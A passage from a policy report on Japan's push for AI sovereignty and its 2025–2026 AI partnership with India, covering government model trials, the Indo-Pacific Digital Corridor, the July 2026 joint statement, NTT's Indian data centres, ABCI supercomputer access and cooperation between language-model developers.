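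Other support is smaller or less certain. According to METI, GENIAC has provided developers with computing time since February 2024. In September 2025, the state's communications research institute and Preferred Networks were preparing a model focused on Japanese culture and institutions, trained partly on about 20 years of collected Japanese text, according to Asia News Network's *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support*. The Daily Star's *Japan plans $19 billion domestic AI project*, citing the newspaper Yomiuri, reported that SoftBank planned to invest a further 2 trillion yen of its own money in AI data centres.

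The second plan adds policies to get data centres built in suitable places. One is "Watt-Bit Collaboration", the joint planning of power lines and data networks. An operator can put servers in a region with spare electricity and send the data to Tokyo by fibre, which is easier than bringing more power to Tokyo.

Takaichi expects public and private investment in physical AI, including semiconductors, to reach 80 trillion yen by fiscal 2040, eighty times the planned aid for the foundation model.

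### Civil servants as test users

The government is also trying to create demand for Japanese models by using them itself, mainly through the civil service's AI platform, Gennai (spelled GENAI in official English texts). The Cabinet calls Gennai an "embodiment" of AI sovereignty because staff can choose among models from different suppliers.

The Digital Agency opened the platform to about 100,000 civil servants on 29 May 2026 and plans to extend it to about 180,000, according to eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). In July the platform still offered Amazon's Nova Lite and several Anthropic models.

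Japanese models joined GENAI, the Digital Agency's government AI platform, through a public call in December 2025. A press release from Customer Cloud (2026), one of the winning companies, lists the seven models the agency selected in March. By the summer, the agency was planning to test models from five companies. Only three of these run on Sakura Internet's cloud: NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes this as the first official use of Sakura within the Government Cloud. Sakura had won full approval only in March, according to Jiji Press' *Sakura Internet Formally Selected as “Govt Cloud” Provider* (2026).

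The agency scheduled several rounds of tests from September to November. A civil servant asks a question, sees answers from different models, and picks the better one without knowing which model wrote it, so a famous name gives no advantage. The agency will also weigh reliability and cost, and use the results to decide what to buy from fiscal 2027.

Blind choices are a good way to find out which model writes the better letter, but they show less about whether a model can carry out a long task on its own, which is the main focus of the second plan. If the Japanese models lose, the agency will have to decide how much quality to give up for a supplier that Washington cannot cut off. It could keep paying for them as a backup, but if few people used them, their makers would get little of the feedback and income the agency hopes to give them.

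Some "domestic" models are built on foreign models or with foreign partners. One of the seven models selected in March, from KDDI and ELYZA, is based on Meta's Llama, and Fujitsu developed Takane with the Canadian company Cohere. Both fit an open idea of sovereignty because the Japanese company can run the model on machines in Japan, though they would fit badly with a policy of self-sufficiency.

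### What the plan promises abroad

The second plan's international measures come mostly near the end, in the part on AI governance. The Cabinet Office uses "ecosystem" for everything around an AI service, including companies, data, computing and rules. Four measures bear directly on the partnerships:

- Japan is to form an international network of trustworthy AI ecosystems "under Japan's leadership", together with like-minded countries.
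- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs is to lead support for AI companies, including those that sell infrastructure, as they expand into the Global South and other markets.
- METI is to "explore" the overseas expansion of the whole data-centre industry.
- Japan is to hold an AI summit "at an early date".

None of these ideas has a budget or target in the plan, and the Cabinet does not name India, France or Malaysia. The wording on data centres is especially cautious. Most of the ideas were also in the first plan, which called for a global network and AI exports to the Global South. The summit and the overseas data centres are new.

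The network could reduce Japan's dependence by giving developers customers in several countries, which would spread the cost of a model that Japan alone could not support. A partner's model could also replace an American one that became unavailable. The Cabinet also wants to lead work on technical standards that let models from different makers work together, which would make switching between them cheaper. These benefits depend on partners having something Japan lacks or buying what Japan makes.

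Exports alone do less to reduce reliance on the United States, since a data centre that a Japanese company builds in South-East Asia may still use Nvidia processors. The state-backed robot model is not chiefly an export product either. When a reporter asked Akazawa about sending it abroad, he said it would go to developers and users in Japan, some of whom might use it in business overseas.

Japan's leadership is also in some tension with the independence it offers other countries. The Cabinet promises to help them build their own AI ecosystems, with models in their own languages, training and infrastructure. A government worried about an American "kill switch" will want to know whether it could run a Japanese system without Japan. If it could, Japan would gain goodwill but be less indispensable than it wants to be.

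### The Indo-Pacific policy and its Digital Corridor

Japan began presenting these ideas to its neighbours before the second plan existed. On 2 May 2026, Takaichi announced an updated version of the Free and Open Indo-Pacific at Vietnam National University in Hanoi. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had launched this policy in 2016 to promote free trade, open sea lanes and the rule of law as Chinese influence grew.

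*The Updated “Free and Open Indo-Pacific (FOIP)”* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) lists three priorities. The first is economic infrastructure "for the age of AI and data", including secure supplies of energy and critical materials. The others are economic growth through cooperation between governments and companies, and security. Takaichi said countries in the region needed "autonomy and resilience" to decide their own future, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Foreign Policy Speech by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae (Summary)*. This is close to the argument for open AI sovereignty, but applied to countries such as Vietnam and Indonesia as well as Japan.

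In the Japanese text of the policy, the government promises to work with its American ally as well as with like-minded countries, and it does not ask those countries to turn away from the United States. When Takaichi complained about single suppliers, she was referring to China.

For AI, the most concrete parts are a programme with South-East Asian countries to develop AI that reflects Asian languages and cultures, and the FOIP Digital Corridor. The corridor brings together several kinds of communications equipment:

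- Undersea cables carry almost all data between continents. Japan's NEC is one of the few companies that can make and lay them over long distances.
- Open RAN is a set of standards for mobile networks. An operator can combine radio equipment and software from different makers, where a traditional network ties it largely to one, such as China's Huawei.
- Satellite links reach islands and ships.
- All-optical networks keep data in the form of light for more of its journey, which saves energy and time. NTT has spent years developing them.

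Japan has products to sell here, and the corridor gives its companies a better chance against Chinese suppliers. A good cable could also make it easier for a data centre in Osaka to serve a customer in Manila. But the same cable would carry that customer's questions to an American model just as well, so the corridor can reduce reliance on Chinese network equipment without changing whose AI people use.

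The Japan Institute of International Affairs in Tokyo (JIIA, 2026) objected that Takaichi's speech introducing these plans only touched on the reasons for a new policy, such as great-power rivalry, protectionism and AI. It added that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had already listed these reasons in 2023, when Japan's situation was much less serious. In its summary of the speech, the prime minister's office gave no budget or completion date for the corridor.

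## India: the regular dialogue and the July 2026 joint statement

Two months after Takaichi announced her updated Indo-Pacific policy in Hanoi, she and Modi issued a joint statement in New Delhi devoted entirely to AI. They endorsed her Digital Corridor, agreed to look for weak points in their AI supply, and cautiously argued for access to the most capable models. The partnership behind the statement was less than a year old, and much of it consisted of older programmes under a new name.

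### How the talks began

Modi and Shigeru Ishiba, Takaichi's predecessor, launched the Japan-India AI Cooperation Initiative (JAI) at a summit in Tokyo in August 2025. According to the summit statement on PMIndia, the Indian prime minister's website, they wanted to cooperate on large language models (the type of AI behind ChatGPT), joint research, exchanges between companies and universities, and data centres in India.

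Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the first projects in *日印AI協力イニシアティブ（JAI）*, its outline of the initiative. They included exchange schemes for students and young researchers, a joint research fund, and technical help from JICA, Japan's aid agency, for India's IT ministry and the state of Telangana. One project, on farming technology, also involved the United States and Australia, so JAI had an American partner from the beginning.

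The ministry's stated reasons changed within a few months. In the original outline, the aim was to work together to solve economic and social problems using AI. By January 2026, in *Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative*, the ministry also cited economic security, greater autonomy in AI and the chance for Japanese companies to enter a fast-growing market. The Week (2026), an Indian magazine, writes that Japan's stated concern in August 2025 was already its reliance on American and Chinese AI. Officials may well have told reporters this, but the ministry's outline did not give that reason.

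On 16 January 2026, foreign ministers Toshimitsu Motegi of Japan and Subrahmanyam Jaishankar of India met in Delhi and agreed to set up an AI Strategic Dialogue, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Japan-India Relations* (2026). The dialogue was meant to draw attention to existing projects, choose priorities and act on them. The ministers also arranged separate talks on economic security, covering semiconductors, critical minerals, communications technology, clean energy and medicines.

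### The first dialogue, in Mumbai and Bengaluru

Japanese and Indian officials held the first AI Strategic Dialogue in Mumbai on 21 April. Takahiro Hanada, a deputy assistant minister in the Japanese foreign ministry's economic bureau, chaired it with Amit Shukla, the joint secretary for cyber diplomacy at India's foreign ministry.

According to *1st Japan-India AI Strategic Dialogue* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two sides compared their foreign policies on AI and discussed working together at the United Nations, at AI summits and in third countries. Ministries then presented projects on AI for industry, the movement of skilled workers, and governance. Hanada called India "a key Global South partner". In *India-Japan hold first Artificial Intelligence Strategic Dialogue in Mumbai* (2026), India's public broadcaster described the scope more ambitiously, as cooperation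 across "the entire AI stack".

The next day the officials moved to Bengaluru, the centre of India's software industry, to introduce companies to each other. Apart from Fujitsu's Indian research arm, the Japanese companies that the ministry named were mostly small:

- EdgeCortix designs chips that run AI models in machines and other devices.
- Highreso rents out computing power.
- Tier IV makes software for self-driving vehicles.
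- Aeterlink works on wireless power.
- I'mbesideyou uses AI to analyse video.
- ONESTRUCTION handles data for the building industry.

The Indian side included Sarvam and BharatGen, which are developing Indian language models. ONESTRUCTION signed a memorandum with DataKaveri Systems, which runs a platform for sharing Indian city data. It was the only signing the ministry reported from the two days.

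Meetings like this can help a start-up find customers in India, but they do little to reduce Japan's reliance on foreign suppliers in the layers of AI technology where that reliance is greatest. EdgeCortix's chips, for instance, cannot replace the Nvidia processors that Noetra plans to use to train its robot model.

### The statement of 2 July and its legal weight

Takaichi visited India from 1 to 3 July with more than 150 Japanese companies. She and Modi released the AI statement on 2 July, together with a general summit statement and declarations on economic security and energy. The Indian text, *India-Japan Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, matches the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English version, *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, almost word for word. The Japanese ministry's version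 has a "[P]" after each of the three memorandums it mentions. This is probably a leftover drafter's mark for "pending", since India counted all three among the results of the visit.

The prime ministers divided the statement into three parts. The table separates what they decided or agreed to do from what they only supported.

| Part | Decided or agreed | Welcomed, encouraged or stressed |
|---|---|---|
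| 1. Governance, safety and cybersecurity | Coordinate in the G20, the OECD and the UN; cooperate more on cybersecurity, especially for critical infrastructure | Cooperation on testing models; a shared library of safety tools; risk-based access to frontier models; protection of children |
| 2. Infrastructure, models and people | Become "strategic research and development partners"; cooperate on data centres, processors and chips; assess vulnerabilities together; work on multilingual and specialised models | Three memorandums on AI development; the goal of inviting 500 Indian AI professionals to Japan by 2030; AI for scientific research |
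| 3. "AI for All" | Help other countries with training, technical assistance and examples of useful AI | The declaration from India's February AI summit; Japan's plan to host a summit |

The statement's verbs are an imperfect guide to how firm each promise is. The leaders only "reaffirmed" the invitation to 500 professionals, which is the statement's only numerical target, but they "decided" to strengthen cooperation on cybersecurity, which could mean anything from a joint exercise to a few more meetings. In its Japanese summary, the foreign ministry wrote only that the two sides had agreed to strengthen that cooperation, which is softer than "decided", so officials do not seem to have chosen every verb with great care.

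The statement almost certainly does not bind either country in law, so India would have no legal claim if Japan lost interest. In a 1978 case about a communiqué by the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey, the International Court of Justice held that a text of this kind could be a binding agreement whatever its title, depending on its terms and the circumstances in which the leaders drew it up. But Takaichi and Modi included no budget, no procedure for disputes and no date on which obligations would begin.

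Only political pressure remains. India's list of results on PMIndia describes the statement as a "roadmap". Modi has accepted an invitation to the next annual summit, in Japan in 2027, and officials on both sides will want progress to report by then.

### Two approaches to governance

Both governments reaffirmed the Hiroshima AI Process, the international principles and code of conduct for advanced AI that Japan launched through the G7 in 2023. They also highlighted a Guidance Note on AI Governance from India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Japan co-chaired the working group that wrote the note.

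The agreement is broad partly because it requires little of either side. Japan's AI Act sets no fines, and India decided in November 2025 that it did not need a separate AI law for now. The leaders added twice in the statement that cooperation should respect "national laws, priorities, and contexts". They did not agree to accept each other's safety tests, define which models count as frontier AI, or set any limits on military AI.

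The two governments also emphasise different things. Japan wants more countries and companies to join the Hiroshima process, which it started, while India wants developing countries to have a larger say in the rules and a larger share of the benefits. The statement accommodates both aims, but the Japanese foreign ministry's one-page summary includes the Hiroshima process and omits the Indian summit and its Guidance Note. India's short description of the statement mentions neither country's documents.

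Cooperation on testing could be more useful to Japan than further agreement on principles, because common tests would make it easier for a Japanese ministry to consider an Indian model as a backup. Both countries have AI safety institutes that could do the work. The leaders only "encouraged relevant institutions to explore cooperation" through the shared library of tools, without assigning the testing to the institutes.

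### Access to models that can find software flaws

In the joint statement, the leaders recognised that models such as Mythos help people defend computer networks but can also help attackers. They wrote that arrangements for "evaluation, controlled release and trusted access" should be based on risk and "attentive to the legitimate cyber-defense needs of responsible partners".

The three terms describe steps in launching a dangerous model. During evaluation, testers measure how well the model can break into software. If it is very good at this, the developer may choose a controlled release, offering the model to a limited group, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Trusted access lets vetted users, such as a bank's security team, use abilities that the developer withholds from the public.

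Takaichi and Modi accepted that such restrictions may be necessary, but they wanted whoever imposes them to consider how dangerous the model is and who needs it for defence. The June order does not seem risk-based, since it treated a security engineer at a Tokyo bank the same as a foreign intelligence officer.

Neither Japan nor India controls a model like Mythos, so the passage is in effect a request to the US government and American developers, who have no obligation to grant it. The leaders did not define a "responsible partner", and in practice the US government or the developer would decide who qualifies. India, which is not a US treaty ally, may have had more reason than Japan to want a general principle in writing. Japan is a treaty ally, and its finance minister was already negotiating for access with the US Treasury secretary.

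If the request succeeded, Japanese and Indian banks would be safer from attack but more reliant on American AI. Japan's Cabinet accepted the same compromise for ministries in its second AI plan.

The Japanese foreign ministry left the sentence on access out of its one-page summary but kept the warning about misuse. The omission may not mean much, given how short the summary is. In its account of the leaders' meeting, the ministry did mention "responses to frontier AI" as one of the statement's subjects.

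### A joint search for weak points

In the second part, the leaders decided to "jointly assess potential opportunities and vulnerabilities across the AI technology stack" from the viewpoint of economic security. This is the decision most relevant to Japan's dependence. The ministry's Japanese summary describes it as starting a joint analysis, but neither text gives a start date or names a lead ministry.

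Governments usually make such an assessment one layer at a time. For chips, officials would list the suppliers and estimate how long stocks would last if deliveries stopped and how quickly users could switch. Nvidia would be near the top of both Japan's and India's lists. Neither country can protect the other from a shortage of Nvidia processors, because neither makes a good substitute. At most, they could share some computing time or lobby the US government together.

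Elsewhere, their strengths are more complementary. Japan makes materials and machines that India needs for its young chip industry, and India has software engineers whom Japanese companies cannot find at home. The word "opportunities" covers both this kind of exchange and the sales Japan hopes to make in India.

Both countries also worry about relying on China for minerals. In the general summit statement, *Advancing a Partnership of Strategic Convergence and Trust*, the leaders criticised economic coercion and "arbitrary export restrictions", and supported the "need to avoid reliance on any one country". The Japanese news agency Jiji Press thought they probably had China in mind (*Takaichi, Modi Agree to Deepen Japan-India Strategic Cooperation*, published by Adnkronos, 2026). That fits the passage, which is mainly about critical minerals. For processors, cloud services and frontier models,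 however, the "one country" would usually be the United States. The leaders did not mention this, and they named neither the United States nor Anthropic in the AI statement.

An honest assessment would require each government to reveal where it is vulnerable, and companies to disclose contracts they normally keep secret. A list of these vulnerabilities would also help anyone planning to cut off supplies. The governments may therefore never publish the results, which would make it difficult for outsiders to know whether the work had led to anything.

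Even a good assessment would only identify problems. The leaders did not promise to supply each other with computing power or models in an emergency. If Washington repeated the June order, neither country would have a duty under the statement to help the other's banks keep their systems running.

### "AI for All" and other countries

The third part takes its title from the main slogan of India's February summit. Modi and Takaichi agreed to help other countries train people, get technical assistance and copy AI projects that have worked elsewhere. They offered no money for this and named no countries.

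The foreign ministry's Japanese summary adds a bracketed subtitle, "cooperation in third countries", which makes the section sound more like a plan for joint projects abroad than an ideal. Japan has wanted such projects since JAI began. According to the launch outline, India hoped to take solutions that worked at home to other developing countries. For example, a crop-advice service built for Indian farmers might suit Kenya better than one designed in Tokyo, and a Japanese company that had worked on the Indian version could help sell it.

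### Why India wants the partnership

On 2 July, Takaichi explained Japan's reasons by citing "the weaponization of economic dependencies", according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. Modi focused more on growth. He said technology would become the "strongest pillar" of the relationship and that Japan's precision technology and India's software skills would complement each other, according to the Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister’s Press Statement during the Joint Press Statement* (2026).

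India also worries about supply. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri, the foreign ministry's top official, said repeated disruptions had made economic security central to relations with Japan, as ThePrint reported in *India-Japan to deepen defence, critical minerals cooperation, says Foreign Secy Misri* (2026). In the summit statement, both leaders endorsed stronger "national capabilities in AI". For India, this means building its own models and data centres, which Japan and several other countries can help it do.

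India has long avoided depending on any single great power. It cooperates with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, but it also belongs to BRICS with China and Russia, and it buys Russian oil and weapons. The launch of JAI fits this pattern. When Modi met Ishiba in August 2025, India was struggling with steep American tariffs, as The Wire noted. Modi then flew from Japan to China, where he met President Xi Jinping.

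India follows the same policy in AI. It co-chaired the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and held a policy roundtable with French researchers on the sidelines, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*. In November 2025, two American policy organisations brought more than 60 people to New Delhi for talks on AI between the United States and India, according to one organiser's report, *Second U.S.-India AI and Technology Dialogue meets in Delhi*. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI that Japan had joined in December 2025.

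In Tokyo in November 2026, Jaishankar described the larger aim as "a multipolar Asia and a multipolar world", according to Open Magazine's *India-Japan Seek ‘Multipolar Asia’, Push Defence Cooperation and Maritime Security* (2026). He meant an order with several centres of power. Japan can support much of this, since it also wants more suppliers and a strong India to balance China. But Japan relies on American troops for its defence, so it has less freedom than India to distance itself from Washington. India is unlikely to give Japanese AI special treatment when it can also choose American, French or Indian products.

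This makes India a useful partner for Japan but probably not an exclusive one. That suits a policy of having many suppliers, but it would be less helpful if Tokyo needed India to take its side in a dispute with Washington over access to AI.

### Meetings since July

India's ambassador to Japan, Nagma Mallick, discussed AI in Tokyo on 29 September with Hideo Fuseida, the head of international affairs at Japan's communications ministry. They "exchanged views on the potential" for more cooperation, according to the Indian news agency IANS (*India and Japan discuss potential for strengthening cooperation in communications, AI*, 2026). This was an ordinary diplomatic meeting, not a second session of the AI Strategic Dialogue, and IANS reported no new project.

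Cyber officials from the four Quad countries, including the United States, met on 13 October. On 19 November the foreign and defence ministers of Japan and India held their "2+2" meeting in Tokyo and agreed to deepen cooperation on AI and other technology, according to the Hindustan Times' *India-Japan 2+2 dialogue* (2026). Motegi and Jaishankar also met separately that day. The Sentinel's *EAM S Jaishankar holds strategic dialogue with Japan in Tokyo* (2026) reported that they agreed to do more in several areas, including AI, the economy and the movement of workers.

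Japan and India do not appear to have held a second AI Strategic Dialogue or published a work plan by early December. The Japanese foreign ministry's list of recent events with India, which runs from mid-September to mid-November, includes events as minor as a cricket match but no AI dialogue. The two governments also do not appear to have published a vulnerability assessment, though they could be working on one in private.

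The leaders agreed to "regular" talks without saying how often, so eight months without a second session does not break their agreement. A meeting in April 2027 would still make the dialogue annual. The leaders did give their ministers a deadline for the 2+2 meeting, the end of 2026, and the ministers met six weeks early.

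## India: data centres, computing power, language models and skilled workers

Kyodo reported in July 2026 that Japan and India would deepen cooperation on data centres. As of early December, the two governments do not appear to have announced a joint data centre. The Japanese telecoms group NTT runs many data centres in India, but it started building them years before the AI partnership. Japan and India have made more specific arrangements for computing time, language models and skilled workers, mostly without new money.

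| Item | Agreement | Money | Work by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint data centres | Leaders' promise to cooperate, July 2026 | No budget | No project announced |
| NTT's own data centres in India | Company investments, older than the partnership | Loans and investments since 2022 | 16 running, 5 under construction |
| Computing time for joint projects | Memorandum signed in June 2026 | No separate budget | No Indian user announced |
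| BharatGen and Japan's National Institute of Informatics | Memorandum in force since July 2026 | No joint budget | No joint model announced |
| Sarvam and Preferred Networks | Memorandum signed by July 2026 | No amount announced | No joint product announced |
| 500 Indian AI professionals in Japan | Goal set in January 2026 | Existing exchange programmes | No count announced |

### The promise on data centres

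In their AI statement, Takaichi and Modi decided to cooperate on "data centers, GPU and other compute resources, and semiconductors". GPUs are the processors that run large models. The leaders named no site, capacity, budget or date. A data centre needs land, a large enough grid connection, a lender and customers, so the promise is still far from becoming a project.

The other summit documents make no firmer commitments. In the general statement, PMIndia's *Advancing a Partnership of Strategic Convergence and Trust for Shared Growth*, the leaders agreed to strengthen cooperation on "trusted and resilient digital infrastructure". India's list of 16 outcomes on PMIndia includes a target of 1,000 biogas plants but no data centre.

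Companies announced 129 memoranda of their own at a business forum in New Delhi during the visit, according to ANI's *Japan-India AI, IT, Agriculture Partnership Deepens* (2026). METI (2026) lists 15 company agreements, none of them for a data centre. The closest is NEC's undersea cable project with BSNL, India's state telecoms company. METI describes the project as infrastructure for AI. A data-centre deal could be among the agreements METI did not list, but governments usually publicise such projects.

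In late August, India was still looking for Japanese partners. Commerce Minister Piyush Goyal told his counterpart Akazawa in Tokyo that "we can work together to promote data centres in India", according to The New Indian Express' *Goyal pitches India as data centre hub during Japan visit* (2026).

### NTT's data centres and who paid for them

NTT runs 16 data centres in India, with a capacity of 237 megawatts, and is building five more with 105 megawatts. These figures come from IFC (2026), the World Bank Group's arm for private investment, which has put money into the business. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) estimated India's total data centre capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts, so NTT has roughly an eighth of it.

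Most of the public money behind this expansion came from two Japanese state-backed bodies: JICT, a fund for communications projects abroad, and the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC). All of the following decisions came before the July statement:

- **October 2022:** JICT received approval to provide up to $86 million, alongside NTT and the leasing company Tokyo Century, according to the communications ministry's outline.
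- **March 2024:** JBIC lent 10.2 billion rupees, or about $122 million, for a data centre in the state of Maharashtra, as TXF's *JBIC finances NTT Group's data centre project in India* reported.
- **May 2024:** JICT added up to $91.2 million, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Approval of Support Decision for Eligible Projects* (2024).
- **March 2025:** JBIC agreed to lend up to 13 billion rupees, about $150 million, for data centres in Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu. Two Japanese banks raised the total to 21.7 billion rupees, according to JBIC's *Loan for Data Center Business of NTT Group in India* (2025).
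- **March 2026:** IFC invested up to about $150 million, after signing the agreement in February.

Together, JICT and JBIC committed up to about $450 million. JBIC made its 2025 loan under an arrangement with state lenders from the United States and South Korea to finance digital infrastructure in India, so even this part of Japan's business there involves the United States.

In its January 2026 outline of the JAI initiative, Japan's foreign ministry counted JICT's support for data centres in Maharashtra as AI cooperation. JICT had first backed NTT's Indian data centres five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

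NTT's newest campus, Bengaluru 4, also opened before the summit, in June 2026. It will have three buildings, each with 22.4 megawatts of power for servers, according to *Bengaluru 4 Data Center campus* by NTT DATA, the group's IT services company. PropNewsTime's *NTT DATA opens Bengaluru data centre campus with 100 MW planned capacity* covered the opening, when only the first building was in operation. A much larger campus that NTT opened in 2025 could eventually reach more than 500 megawatts, according to NTT DATA.

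A project in Hyderabad is closer to a joint AI data centre. In April 2025 NTT DATA, the Indian cloud company Neysa and the state government of Telangana signed a memorandum for a 400-megawatt cluster with 25,000 GPUs. They put the investment at about $1.2 billion, according to Evertiq's *NTT signs MoU to set up $1.2B AI data centre cluster* (2025). The cluster would be larger than all of NTT's operating data centres in India combined. But since IFC counted only 105 megawatts under construction across NTT's Indian business, most of the Hyderabad capacity was probably not yet under construction in mid-2026.

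NTT planned to keep expanding its data centres with investment and loans from JICT and JBIC, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *日印経済安全保障協力ファクト・シート2.0* (2026), a fact sheet for the July summit that gave no amounts. In Inc42's *NTT Data India To Spend $500 Mn On AI, Data Centres*, NTT DATA's India chief also spoke of spending $500 million over 12 to 18 months on growth areas including AI and data centres. Some of that would go to "sovereign cloud" services for Indian financial companies, which want more control over where their data is stored and who can access it.

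American companies plan to invest far more in India than Japan's NTT DATA has. NTT DATA said in 2025 that it had invested $3 billion in India's digital infrastructure over a decade. Between October and December of that year, Google announced $15 billion for AI infrastructure in India, Microsoft $17.5 billion and Amazon $35 billion, according to The New Indian Express. American companies could therefore dominate India's data-centre industry even if India accepts Japanese investment.

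NTT's data centres also add little to Japan's own supply of AI. NTT provides space, electricity, cooling and network connections to many tenants, who often bring their own servers. A tenant may be an American cloud company with racks of Nvidia processors.

A Japanese developer could rent data centre space in India to train a model, which could help if Japan ran short of electricity or suitable sites. Training can happen far from users because nobody is waiting for an answer while it runs. The developer would still need to buy the processors, and would have to follow Indian law on any data it sent there.

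### Chip factories

Japanese companies have more definite plans in semiconductors. According to the foreign ministry's fact sheet, the chipmaker Renesas has invested in a plant that the Indian company CG Power runs in the state of Gujarat. The plant does "back-end" work, which means cutting finished wafers into chips, putting them in protective packages and testing them. Tokyo Electron has a partnership with Tata Electronics and plans an office in Dholera, the Gujarat industrial zone where Tata is building India's first large commercial chip factory. Fujifilm has told the state government that it intends to invest in making chip materials there.

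None of this will soon produce a substitute for Nvidia's processors. Tata plans to start with circuits of 28 nanometres and larger, which suit cars and household electronics, but AI processors need much finer ones. Rohm, another Japanese chipmaker, has signed memoranda with Tata and Suchi Semicon on power semiconductors, which control electric current in cars and power supplies.

Japan benefits mainly because a new chip industry will develop using Japanese machines and chemicals. This would strengthen what the Cabinet calls indispensability and give Japanese suppliers customers outside China, Taiwan and South Korea.

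### The memorandum on computing time

The most practical government agreement is a memorandum between METI and IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme. Jiji Press' *Japan, India to Sign MOU on AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that the two sides expected to sign it at India's AI summit in February. They signed it on 26 June, during the suspension of Anthropic's models, but Jiji had already reported in February that the aim was to reduce reliance on the United States and China.

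METI carries out its side of the work through GENIAC, its support programme for AI developers. *MeitY India AI － 経産省 日印AI協力覚書（MoC）の概要*, a one-page summary from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the two programmes' plans. They plan to introduce companies to each other, help them enter each other's markets, hold joint webinars, offer internships and incentives for joint projects, and support access to computing resources.

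Jiji Press' *Japan, India Sign Memorandum on AI Development* (2026) reported that Japan would give the Indian side access to a supercomputer run by the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), though the summary does not mention a particular computer. Three days later, the agency's *Japan, India to Collaborate on Biogas-Fueled Vehicles* (2026) described the offer a little differently, reporting that private companies from both countries would be able to use the machine for joint development.

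The second description is closer to India's official one. PMIndia refers to "support for joint projects through access to computing resources", so an Indian start-up might need a Japanese partner before it could apply. Sahdev wrote that Indian researchers could use the computing resources and that India would help with Japan's shortage of engineers in exchange. The published summaries do not describe this exchange.

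The AIST machine is almost certainly ABCI 3.0. According to the OECD's *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026), METI funds it, and companies, universities and government bodies can already use it, with priority for national research. METI could therefore offer time on it without building anything new.

On 29 June, the Monday after the signing, the machine's operators announced that "non-residents" could apply from the next day to a programme for speeding up AI development. The notice (ABCI, 2026) does not mention India and may be a routine step in the yearly application process. Non-residents have their own category because Japan also has export controls, and AIST has to consider whether a foreign user could obtain sensitive technology through the machine. An Indian developer would depend on Japanese screening, much as Japanese banks depended on American screening for Mythos.

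On 30 October, ABCI announced that it was ending the issue of points, the credits that users spend on computing time, for fiscal 2026. An Indian team that was slow to apply may already have missed its chance for this fiscal year, and the next one starts in April 2027.

### How much the supercomputer can do

ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 Nvidia H200 processors. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it, and Nvidia also supplied the network connecting the processors, according to HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise to deliver AIST’s next-generation supercomputer, for generative AI* (2024). The machine's theoretical peak is about 6.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second at the precision developers commonly use for AI.

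Developers estimate the number of calculations needed to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of text fragments it reads, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. The whole of ABCI would need four weeks to train it if the machine ran at 40 per cent of its peak speed, which is fairly typical.

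No joint project will get all of ABCI. With a twentieth of it, the same training would take about a year and a half, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. But that share could train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens in about eight days, or adapt a larger model to, for example, Japanese engineering documents. Access to ABCI could therefore be a real help to a start-up testing an idea, but of very little use to a company hoping to compete with Anthropic.

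ABCI is small by the standards of 2026. Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia processors at one site in Memphis in 2025. ABCI's processors draw a little over 4 megawatts at full power, and Sahdev noted that American companies were planning single AI campuses of a gigawatt each. Even the data centre that Noetra plans for its robot model would have more than four times as many processors as ABCI, and newer ones.

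India may also need ABCI less than the news reports suggested. Jiji wrote that India lacked supercomputers and data centres, but by late 2025 IndiaAI was already offering Indian developers about 38,000 processors at subsidised prices, six times as many as ABCI has. The processors were also mostly American designs.

According to the foreign ministry's fact sheet, Japan's aid agency, JICA, is supporting a new AI research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad, including the installation of equipment. JICA has also used yen loans to try out AI in forest management, public transport and efforts to prevent conflicts between people and elephants.

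### Four model developers and their chips

The leaders welcomed two memoranda between developers of language models. One connects BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian project, with the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a research institute in Tokyo. The other is between two companies, Sarvam in Bengaluru and Preferred Networks in Tokyo. All four have trained models from scratch, so these partnerships involve more than adapting a Chinese or American model.

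| Developer | Model | Release | Parameters | Training chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BharatGen | Param2 | February 2026 | 17 billion | Nvidia |
| NII | LLM-jp-3 172B | December 2024 | 172 billion | Nvidia |
| Sarvam | Sarvam 105B | February 2026 | 105 billion | Nvidia |
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo-100B | 2024 | 100 billion | Nvidia |

Parameter counts are not directly comparable, because Param2 and Sarvam 105B are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text. Sarvam 105B uses about 10 billion at a time, so it costs much less to run than its size suggests. Preferred Networks has moved to smaller models since PLaMo-100B. Its PLaMo 2.0 Prime, which Japan's Digital Agency chose for trials with civil servants, has about 31 billion parameters. DeepSeek's V3, the Chinese model whose architecture Rakuten used, has 671 billion.

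A memorandum between India's BharatGen and Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) took effect on 1 July 2026. The partners want to exchange researchers and develop language models that are better at scientific reasoning. The Indian Institute of Technology Bombay leads BharatGen, which also involves eight other institutes and covers more than 22 Indian languages, according to NII. NII announced no budget, timetable or size for a joint model.

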